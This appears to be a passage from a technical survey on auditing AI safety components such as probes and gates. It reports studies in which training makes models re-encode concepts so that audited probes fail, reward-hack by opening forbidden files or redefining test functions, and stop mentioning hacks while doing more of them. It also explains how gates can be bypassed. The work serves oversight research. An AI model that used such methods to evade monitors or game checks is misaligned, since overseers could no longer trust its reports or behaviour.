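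Finally, the concept can survive in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose one activation in a layer is a random sign, s, and another is s × c, where c is the concept, also +1 or −1. The pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when c is +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when c is −1. Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, but multiplying the two activations gives c exactly. Something similar happened in the bird classifier when the researchers removed all linear traces of the background from one of its middle layers. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC was 0.44 and a new linear probe's was 0.59, but a nonlinear probe's stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers, because the layers in between had converted the background information back into a linear form.

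To distinguish these outcomes, Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original probe:

| Level | What the monitor is | What it can still find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | A concept that the probe still reads |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | A concept in a nonlinear code |
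| 4 | A probe at another layer | A concept that is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Signs of the concept in the text or image itself |

An audited component has to work at level 1, because people audited that particular probe. If it works only at level 2, they could build and audit a replacement, but the installed component would give wrong readings until they did.

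### Gradients through the probe

A probe's score can affect training in two ways. Suppose the model writes a harmful answer and the probe gives it a high score. If the score is used only in the reward, training makes the model less likely to write that answer. If gradients also pass through the probe, training adjusts the weights so that the same answer would get a lower score, which it can do by changing the model's activations without changing the text.

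Fel and colleagues compared passing gradients through a probe with using the probe only as a reward. They tested both methods on Mistral-7B and on a version of Llama-3-8B from which other researchers had removed the refusal behaviour. The original probe read layer 19 and separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.87. This fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when gradients passed through a probe, whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it during training. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the probe served only as a reward.

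Even after training with gradients, a new linear probe could still find the harm easily, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. The harm had been re-encoded, and more training re-encoded it further. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, while new linear probes still reached at least 0.83. A copy of the original probe at another layer would not have helped much, because original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

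A probe can still work after the concept's direction changes. In Mistral, the average difference between harmful and harmless activations rotated by up to 62 degrees when gradients passed through the probe. It rotated by about 50 degrees when a reward came from a frozen copy of the model, but in that case the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. An auditor should therefore test whether the probe still separates harmful from harmless activations, rather than rely on the angle.

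The researchers saw the same pattern in reward hacking. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers from one file to reach a target. A second file, which it was told not to open, contained the exact target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score for prohibited actions from the reward nearly eliminated this, and the model solved 96 to 98% of problems honestly by the end. When gradients passed through the score, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance. When they didn't, it stayed between 87% and 90%. The model behaved well in both cases, so no one could have told from its behaviour alone that the probe had failed.

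The results on harmful answers come from one training run per setting, while those on the forbidden file are averages over three.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A slightly earlier study reached a more favourable conclusion about passing gradients through a probe. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained the same kinds of model to avoid harmful answers, using a probe's score z at each token in the loss:

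probe loss = max(0, 1 + z)

Positive scores indicate harm, and the loss is zero once z is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original.

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero while the harm score, an automated grade from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The activations had crossed to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the model still gave harmful answers. With a probe updated after every training step, the harm score fell much further and general abilities hardly changed. The method also worked for honesty. Qwen3-14B's score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

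Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the figures for the original models, and they concluded that their method doesn't cost people oversight. In terms of the five levels, these are new linear probes, at whichever layer worked best. Fel and colleagues agree that such probes still work. They reran the method and found that the probe from before training no longer did:

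| | Harm score | Harmless requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradients through an updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradients through an updated probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

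The teams therefore disagree partly about what it means to keep a model monitorable. The answer from Libon and colleagues is good enough for someone who can fit a new probe whenever the model changes, but not for a component that people audited once and then installed.

The two studies also froze different things, which explains why a frozen probe failed in one and a frozen reader did best in the other. Libon and colleagues froze the probe but let it read the changing activations of the model in training. Fel and colleagues had a frozen copy of the whole original model read the text, and computed the score from the copy's activations. Training could change the text but not how the copy represented it.

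There is disagreement about which method gives better behaviour. In the rerun, no setting of the gradient method got the harm score below 0.15 while keeping general abilities and answering at least 80% of harmless requests. The reward did so easily but made the models refuse many more harmless requests, and after long training their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. Models trained with the gradient method explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request instead, such as by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many of their other answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. Neither method reliably taught the model to decline harmful requests and answer the rest.

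### Penalties without gradients

Using a probe's score without gradients looks safer, and an earlier study of toxic language also suggests this. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma-3-1B write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments and trained it to prefer the one that a probe rated least toxic. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC afterwards was 0.977. When an ordinary text classifier picked the preferred responses instead, the share fell further, to 11%, but new probes detected toxicity less well, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.93, so training can evidently make a concept harder to detect even when it doesn't use a probe.

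They also trained the model on toxic text with a penalty whose gradients passed through a frozen probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty, and retraining the probe reversed the drop. The drop was much smaller than in the studies of harmfulness, but the penalty also had little effect, reducing toxic responses only from 38% to 35%. These results come from a single run of a small model, tested on 100 prompts.

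*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the main evidence against relying on rewards alone. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. A probe read the activations of the model being trained, and the researchers lowered the reward whenever the probe flagged an answer, without passing gradients through the probe. They repeated every experiment ten times, and most runs with the probe still ended in cheating.

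The model first came to favour kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Later, its activations changed too. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the same text to the original model and the trained one and compared the probe's scores:

representation drift = score on the trained model's activations − score on the original model's activations

On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored the same text an average of 0.24 lower than before, even though training had never adjusted the activations through the probe.

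The cause of this drift is unclear. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a probe's penalty. But Wong and colleagues found somewhat more drift when the penalty made up a larger part of the reward, and none when they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Models in some of the runs with discarded answers still learned to cheat, so learning to cheat doesn't seem to be enough to cause the drift.

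The results also conflict less than they seem to, because AUROC measures only how a probe ranks answers. Suppose harmful answers score around 0.8, harmless ones around 0.3, and a gate blocks everything above 0.6. If all scores fall by 0.3, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the gate lets the harmful answers through because they now score around 0.5. An AUROC of 0.84 after training therefore doesn't guarantee that a gate with a fixed threshold still works. Auditors would have to recheck the threshold as well as the ranking.

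A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict on whether each answer cheated and replacing it with a wrong one at random 10% or 30% of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate at the start. Training can exploit a real monitor's mistakes because the monitor repeats them whenever the same trick appears, but random mistakes have no such pattern.

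Adding a second monitor may not solve this, because monitors can share weaknesses. When a large language model served as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43% over the first three runs. Three other judges not used in the training did 30 to 34% worse on the same answers. One trick was to add an explanation after the code, which appeared in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and 29% with one.

Even a component made of readable text can fail in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not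 mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The model could hack without writing about it first, so training could remove the words and leave the behaviour. The written plans in AuditPlan could have the same problem if developers penalised their content.

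### Protecting the component during training

Freezing the component's weights is the simplest and weakest precaution. The frozen probe in the study by Libon and colleagues failed, and UpSafe°C lost part of its protection when Sun and colleagues retrained the rest of the network around its frozen safety experts.

Freezing every layer that feeds the component is much stronger. The activations for a given text then can't change, so neither can the score. Fel and colleagues tried this with an image model, training only the part above the probe. The penalties raised accuracy on unusual combinations of bird and background almost to the level of a model trained on balanced photographs, and the original probe could still detect the background. The drawback is that training can't improve the frozen layers, which make up about half the network if the probe is in the middle of a language model. Freezing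 also doesn't prevent a bypass, because the later layers could still learn to ignore the component.

A frozen copy of the whole model avoids that problem, because the model itself can keep learning. But each answer must then also be run through the copy, which is a large network even if the probe on it is small. The copy also receives only the text, so the probe could miss a false report that reads like a true one, even if the activations of the model that wrote it reveal the difference.

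Blocking gradients through the probe takes little compute, and there is fairly direct evidence that it helps. Fel and colleagues took a training method that read harm from a frozen copy of the model and added gradients through a fixed probe on the trained model's own activations. This addition alone lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Even with these gradients blocked, other changes to the weights can still shift the activations, as the drift in the cheating experiments shows.

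Refitting lets the probe follow a concept as it moves, but it is hard to choose how often to refit. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with a linear filter that they recomputed at regular intervals. When updates were 20 or more steps apart, the concept had time to return in linear form, and a linear probe could account for at least 90% of its variation. When updates were 10 or fewer steps apart, a linear probe could account for almost none of it. The network still used the concept, though. A nonlinear probe could account for 99% of the variation, and the network's accuracy stayed close to the best possible. Frequent refitting had favoured a nonlinear code that the linear filter couldn't remove.

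That code was useful only because a later layer could decode it. When the researchers removed the nonlinear block after the filter, accuracy fell to 50%. So a component near the end of a network might be harder to circumvent this way than one in the middle. The language models trained against harm probes showed little sign of such a code. Nonlinear probes detected harm in them only slightly better than linear probes did, and the gap was about the same in models trained without a penalty. Even so, every refit produces a new component. If the audit examines a particular set of weights, people would have to repeat it after each update, or audit the refitting procedure and its training examples instead.

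If the probe is used only as a reward, developers must choose how strongly to apply it. In the cheating experiments, weak penalties didn't stop the cheating, while strong ones stopped more of it but tended to cause more drift. At the highest setting, 40% of runs broke down and the model gave almost only wrong answers. A probe trained on examples of cheating from the same task suppressed the cheating well, but its scores still drifted by −0.32 in runs with a new ordering of the training data, so the model's good behaviour again hid the probe's declining accuracy.

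Wong and colleagues recommend discarding flagged answers rather than penalising them when the monitor is a probe. In two other tasks, they combined this with a lower threshold and easier problems. In medical conversations, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combination cut this behaviour by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that incentive, while performance fell by about 1 point. In biography writing, where the model could earn reward by inventing details, the combination cut cheating by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the invented details in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

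## How could anyone verify that the decision really passes through the component?

Training can leave an audited component in place while the decision moves elsewhere, so someone has to test the finished model. In a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, a small built-in gate after layer 16 reads the residual stream at every token and outputs a number, near +1 for "block" and near −1 for "permit". The gate adds this verdict to the stream, and developers have trained the later layers to comply only if the verdict is "permit". Auditors have examined the gate and know how it responds to any activations, but they don't know whether the later layers follow it, because those layers also receive everything else in the stream.

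Auditors could force the gate's output each way, swap it between matched requests, and try to predict the decision from everything except the gate. They would then repeat these tests on unfamiliar kinds of input, and again after each new round of training.

### Forcing the verdict

In the first test, auditors overwrite the gate's output and look at what the model writes. The test is most informative when they force the verdict to "block" on a request the model would normally answer, such as one for a cake recipe. If the model still gives the recipe, the decision has bypassed the gate. Most harmful requests are less useful, because the model might have refused them anyway. Jailbreaks that normally succeed are an exception, since they should fail once the verdict is "block".

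Forcing the component to output "permit" on harmful requests shows whether other parts of the model can also produce refusals. If they can, the component still works as a checkpoint, because only permission has to depend on it.

This test would show that the gate in the two-path calculation never changed a decision, even though it had about a third of the total weight. The output was 0.32g + 0.67u, where g was the gate and u the bypass, so the sign follows u whether auditors set g to +1 or −1. If they set g to +10 or −10 instead, the sign follows g every time, and the gate seems to be in full control. Auditors therefore have to use values that the gate produces in ordinary use.

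Auditors should also judge the model's written responses rather than internal scores, because Frank measured clear internal effects for a head whose removal hardly changed the written refusals. A pass shows that the model followed the component's verdicts on the requests tested, but not whether those verdicts were right.

### Self-repair

Many researchers delete a part instead of forcing it to another value, and later parts of the network may then compensate. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair by comparing how much a part directly adds to the right token's score with how much the score falls when the part is removed. If a part adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts have restored 0.3. In *The Hydra Effect*, this compensation restored about 70% of the loss at the middle layers of a 7-billion-weight model. The model compensated even though its developers had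 never switched off random parts during training, a common practice that other researchers had suspected was the cause.

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that divides the stream by its size before the unembedding. Suppose the stream has two entries, 6 for refusal and 8 for everything else. Its size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so refusal scores 0.6 after the division. Removing a head that supplied 2 of the 6 would lower the score to 0.4 if the divisor stayed at 10. But the size also falls, to about 8.9, so the score is about 0.45. Normalisation has restored about a quarter of the loss, although no other part of the model has changed its output.

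Self-repair can make a working gate look irrelevant. Even if the gate makes every decision in the intact model, a normally inactive backup may take over when auditors delete it. The behaviour then stays the same, and the auditors may wrongly conclude that the gate never mattered.

Deletion can also make a bypassed gate look necessary. Compensation varies between prompts, so a backup may be weak on the test prompts and strong on others. Deleting a part can disrupt later layers even if they didn't need its information. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted output. Rushing and Nanda found that setting a head's output to zero sometimes raised the score of the right token, even though the head had been contributing to that token.

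*The Hydra Effect* describes another way for a deletion to have no effect. Suppose the gate writes 1 and a later block cancels it by writing −1. The sum is 0, and it stays 0 after auditors delete the gate because the later block then has nothing to cancel. With a backup that writes 1 only when the gate is missing, the sum is 1 before and after the deletion. Deleting the gate therefore changes nothing in either case, even though the gate fully controls the sum when there is a backup and has no influence when its output is cancelled. Auditors can tell the cases apart by recording what the later block writes.

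Forcing the component to output the opposite verdict avoids some of these ambiguities, because the later layers still receive a value of the usual kind. If those layers override the forced verdict, the decision is bypassing the component.

### Swapping the gate's output

For the second test, auditors need pairs of requests that differ mainly in harm, such as "Delete the duplicate backup" and "Delete the only backup". Swapping the gate's outputs between the two requests should swap the decisions. Auditors should also swap outputs between requests with the same verdict, such as two harmless requests on different subjects. If that changes the decision, the exact value of the gate's output leaks information beyond the verdict.

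The theory of causal abstraction provides a formal standard for this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, compare a network with a simple program and match a variable in the program to a part of the network. A program for the gate would have one intermediate variable:

harmful = whether the request seeks harm

decision = refuse if harmful, otherwise comply

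Here "harmful" corresponds to the gate's output. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every base request b and source request s,

network's decision on b, with the gate's output from s = program's decision on b, with "harmful" from s

The share of pairs on which the two sides agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A network can answer every input correctly and still fall short of this standard. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that should output "true" only if both its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

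V₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

V₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if V₁ + V₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are right. In the matching program, V₁ stands for the first input and V₂ for the second. Now run the network on (1, 0), where V₁ is 0.45, and insert the V₂ of 0.5 from (0, 1). The program has two true values and answers "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it answers "false". Each variable contains a little of the other input, and the network was relying on it. Across all possible swaps, the network agrees with the program 81.25% of the time.

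### Training a variable to play its role

Geiger and colleagues also turned the test into a training method, interchange intervention training. They run the network on one input with a value inserted from another, and train it to match the program's answer. A single update raised the tiny network's interchange accuracy to 100%. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs of inputs, the program is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

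The method was tried on images of four handwritten digits, in which the first digit determined which of the other three the network should name. The test images had digits in positions where those digits had never appeared in training.

| | Right answers, training | Right answers, test | Swaps matching the program, training | Swaps matching the program, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
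| Training with labelled variables | 99.6% | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

For the second row, the researchers attached classifiers to the relevant activations and trained the network so that each classifier could read its digit. This made almost no difference, so giving a gate accurately labelled flags may not be enough to make the rest of the model use them. The method also depended on swapping values between different positions in the image. When they swapped values only within the same position, the network got 0.1% of the test images right.

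The method can miss other parts that affect the decision, because it swaps only the parts that correspond to a variable in the program. Suppose two other parts also detect harm, and on harmful requests one adds 5 to the refusal score while the other subtracts 5. Their effects cancel, so every swap of the gate gives the expected decision. If later training weakened one of them, the other could override the gate.

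*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) adds a strictness loss to close this gap. It also swaps the activations of parts that should play no role, and penalises any resulting change in the output. Its 16 main models scored 100% on both kinds of swap, but these were small transformers trained on simple programs, and the loss guarantees nothing about inputs unlike those in training. It can also be hard to satisfy. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports attempts to train transformers for 30 more programs. Of these, 21 failed to reproduce their program on held-out inputs, and only 8 were usable. In a chat model, a strictness loss would have to compare decisions rather than whole replies, since the rest of the network should still determine the wording.

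More recent work has used interchange mostly to study language models rather than train them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) tests a proposed account of how a model tracks what characters in a story believe. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to train a map that locates a feature inside a model.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to report their own internal signals, such as the activation of one neuron at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the natural activations. But when the researchers overwrote the signal during a run, reports on signals in late layers followed the new value no better than chance, except near the end of the text. The models had been inferring the signal from correlated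 information, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

Adding forced values to training removed most of this bypass. It also made the reports more accurate on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali web pages. The improvement carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

Tang and colleagues warn against testing only with forced values, because a model could learn to detect and correctly report tampering with a signal without being able to read the natural signal. An audit of the gate likewise needs to test both forced and natural verdicts. Reporting a neuron's activation is also far simpler than deciding whether to refuse, so it remains open whether this kind of training could make a chat model's refusals depend on a gate.

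### Predicting the decision without the gate

In the third test, auditors subtract the gate's contribution from the stream after layer 16 and train a classifier to predict the model's decision from what remains. The classifier will usually succeed, but this alone is only weak evidence that the decision bypasses the gate, because the gate computed its verdict from the same stream.

The test is more useful if auditors hold the verdict constant. Suppose the gate outputs "block" on 1,000 requests and the model answers 30 of them anyway. Chat models pick their words partly at random, which could explain some of those answers. But if a classifier that reads the rest of the stream can pick out the 30 with an AUROC of 0.9, something other than the gate and chance is probably determining them. With D for the decision, G for the gate's output and R for the remaining activations, the condition for no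 bypass is

I(D;R | G) = 0

which means that once G is known, R contains no further information about D.

A classifier that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because it may be too simple to find the kind of nonlinear code that the third monitoring level is meant to catch. If the model refuses all 1,000 requests, there is no variation to predict, so auditors have only the result of the first attempt. That result is still a warning, because if the rest of the stream contains enough information to make the decision, later training could start to use it.

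### New kinds of input, new rounds of training

The fourth step is necessary because, in the experiment with digits, the ordinarily trained network matched the program much less often on unfamiliar images. Auditors should therefore hold out whole kinds of input, such as a language, a cipher, very long conversations or documents that a tool returns. Holding out a random tenth of the same requests would hardly test how the gate handles unfamiliar input. If the gate works on a dozen held-out kinds, it is more likely to work on the next one, but nobody can list every kind in advance.

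The fifth step is to repeat the earlier steps after each round of training, with new classifiers for the third test, because new weights can change both what the gate reads and how the model uses its verdict.

Changes that developers make only to save memory or computation count too. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B to run entirely on integers. At 13.7% of positions, the converted model's most likely next word or word piece differed from the original's.

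### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose auditors run 3,000 independent tests and never see a bypass. If the true bypass rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

After about 3,000 tests with no failures, testers can rule out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. In general, the limit after n clean tests is about 3/n.

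| Independent tests | Bypasses seen | Highest plausible rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% |

Independence matters because ten rewordings each of 300 requests may be worth little more than 300 tests, which would give a limit of 1%. Swaps can mislead in the same way, because 3,000 requests make almost 9 million ordered pairs, but the pairs all come from the same 3,000 requests. If auditors divide 3,000 tests equally among 30 languages, each language gets 100 tests and a limit of 3%.

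Whoever grades the replies will also make mistakes. If the grader misses one bypass in five, the upper limit on the bypass rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a large service. With 10 million requests a day of the kind tested, that rate would mean up to 10,000 bypasses a day.

The limit applies only to requests that arise in the same way as the test requests, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. If one request in a million has a wording that triggers a bypass, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker who finds the wording can use it every time. Auditors can search for such wordings too, but a search that finds nothing doesn't establish how often requests bypass the component. Anderson made the same objection to tiger teams.

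### A guarantee from the wiring

Auditors wouldn't need to estimate the bypass rate if every path to the output went through the gate. A network's operations form a graph, with each operation connected to those that use its result. A program can delete the gate from this graph and search for a remaining path from the request to the reply. In the imagined model, it would find one, because the residual stream bypasses the gate.

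To close that route, developers could connect the gate to separate software that releases each token only if the verdict is "permit". The later layers could still compute a harmful answer, but the software would not release it to the user without that verdict. Self-repair couldn't undo this, because, as *The Hydra Effect* notes, an intervention in such a network can change only what comes after it, and nothing in the network comes after the release check. Developers would also avoid forcing all of the model's language through a narrow channel. When Madsen and colleagues did that to a Steerling model by removing the residual term, its accuracy fell noticeably.

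This kind of guarantee doesn't depend on the weights, so it covers every input, including those an attacker chooses, and it holds after any training that leaves the connections unchanged. Auditors would still have to repeat their tests on new inputs and after new training, but only to check whether the gate's decisions are right.

The guarantee covers only what the graph includes. The graph of the main system won't show a second copy of the model that the provider runs without the release check, or a separate route by which the model can send commands to a tool.

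### Confirming which weights ran

The auditors test a particular set of weights, but a customer or regulator sees only the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that might secretly substitute another model to save money. A provider could likewise run a version without the gate. To make such a substitution detectable, auditors can publish a hash of the weights they examined. This short string would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a weight. The provider then has to show that its replies came from weights with that hash.

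Trusted hardware is one way to show this, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works. The processor encrypts the model's memory so that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter it. When the system starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one, a process called attestation. Because the hardware measures the software at launch, that software should check the hash of the weights, and auditors would need to examine the software along with the gate.

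*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that attestation reduced the throughput of language models on NVIDIA's H100 chips by only 4 to 8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs. But the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 protection. If the provider being checked owns the data centre, it has physical access to the machine.

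A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider produces the reply along with evidence that the reply follows from the prompt and the committed weights, and anyone can check this evidence without having the weights. Such proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight model.

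Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead.

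| | Extra computation | Size of proof | Hides the weights? | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 41–50 times the cost of the reply | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | No | Every token of the reply, including random choices |
| FlashProve | 70–95 times | 18.8 MB | Yes | By default, one token, checked against the most likely choice |

The last column matters for a safety gate. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random choices between words. A provider could therefore generate many replies and send whichever one it preferred. Sable prevents this by fixing the random seed in advance, but it reveals some of the model's internal values. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. FlashProve's method of hiding weights limits how many batches of proofs one commitment can serve. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that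 limit.

If Sable's cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights, proving a reply of this length from the imagined 8-billion-weight model would cost about 1.6 cents, or $16,000 a day for a million daily replies. Proving only a random sample of replies is cheaper. If the provider used other weights for 1% of its replies, proofs of 300 randomly chosen replies would expose it with 95% probability. The provider must commit to each reply before it learns which ones it must prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* instead reduces the cost by checking only a sample of the computation within a reply. The evidence is about 3.4 MB, and a client can verify it in 12 milliseconds.

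The proof has to include the gate, the 16 layers that feed it, and the rule that releases the reply. Proving only the gate would be easier because it is tiny, but that would show only that the gate outputs "permit" for certain activations, and the provider could supply activations from a harmless request. Auditors would also have to run their bypass tests on the integer version of the model, because the proof covers replies from that version.

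## How much can a small component judge about a much larger model?

Suppose the gate in the imagined 8-billion-weight model passes every test, so that no reply gets out unless the gate allows it. The gate could be a linear probe. If the activations have 4,096 entries, the probe has one weight for each entry plus a threshold, a total of 4,097 numbers that an auditor could print on a few pages. But the meaning of those numbers depends on the 16 layers that compute the activations, which have about 4 billion weights, roughly a million for every number in the probe.

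Suppose a probe reads two activations, h₁ and h₂, and blocks any request for which 2h₁ − h₂ is positive. Earlier layers store the harmfulness of a request in h₁ and its politeness in h₂. A harmful request with activations (3, 1) scores 5, so the probe blocks it. Now suppose an engineer swaps h₁ and h₂ in every other part of the network that reads or writes them. The model would write exactly the same replies as before, but the probe would receive (1, 3) for the same request, score it −1 and let it through. The probe itself has not changed, so an auditor who examined only the probe would have approved both versions.

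The example also shows that a small gate depends on the larger model's competence. The probe's 4,097 numbers don't contain knowledge of nerve agents, so it can only detect a judgement that the lower layers have already made. A component that judged requests independently would need to understand chemistry, foreign languages and disguises, which would make it large. Size does seem to help. When Google DeepMind disguised cyberattacks as stories, a full language model missed half as many as the best small probe did.

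### Reading, testing and proving

Auditors can read a small network's weights, test it on examples, or prove statements about all its possible inputs.

To interpret a linear probe, auditors have to find out what its direction represents inside the model. They can collect the texts the probe scores highest and compare its direction with those of known concepts, such as chemistry or anger. This is mostly research on the large model, and the people who do it have become less ambitious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help safety within 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

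The new priorities still include monitors that read activations. Lindsey expects that reading a model's replies and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve, because they do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text already support some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For an audited component, they are therefore useful for finding mistakes but a poor basis for certifying that there are none. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many techniques as "poorly understood".

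Testing doesn't require understanding the weights, and the limit of about 3/n after n clean tests applies to wrong verdicts as well as to bypasses. Wrong verdicts are harder to count, though, because auditors have to know the right verdict for every request, and people disagree about many of them. To detect a bypass, auditors only have to force the gate to "block" and check whether the model answers anyway.

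Formal verification would cover every input in a defined set, including ones nobody has tried. This is easy for a linear probe, because a change of size ε in the activations can lower the score by at most ε times the length of the weight vector. With weights (3, 4), that length is 5. Activations of (1, 1) score 7, so after any change of size 1 the score is still at least 2. The same calculation works when the vectors have 4,096 entries.

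Hidden neurons make verification much harder. A common type, the ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is linear and a verifier can handle it as above, but a probe with 64 such neurons can have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 18 billion billion. Verifiers save time by ruling out most patterns in groups. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier, Reluplex, worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to prove that slight pixel changes to one picture can't change its label. The layers below the gate are about a thousand times larger than those classifiers.

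The main obstacle is deciding what to prove, and a bigger verifier would not remove it. In the image case, the set of inputs is easy to define, and everyone agrees that a slightly altered picture of a cat should keep its label, but nobody has a formula for the set of harmful requests. Small changes in the activations don't correspond to changes of wording either, because rewording a request can change the activations a lot. Auditors can prove that a gate with 20 yes-or-no flags applies its rule correctly, but they can't prove that the flag "asks how to build a weapon" is set whenever it should be.

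### A theorem about weak filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, cleverer design can't make up for a component's small size. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it on to the model. The designers can query the model as often as they like while training the filter, but in use the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's weights or activations. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, which rules out simply rejecting everything.

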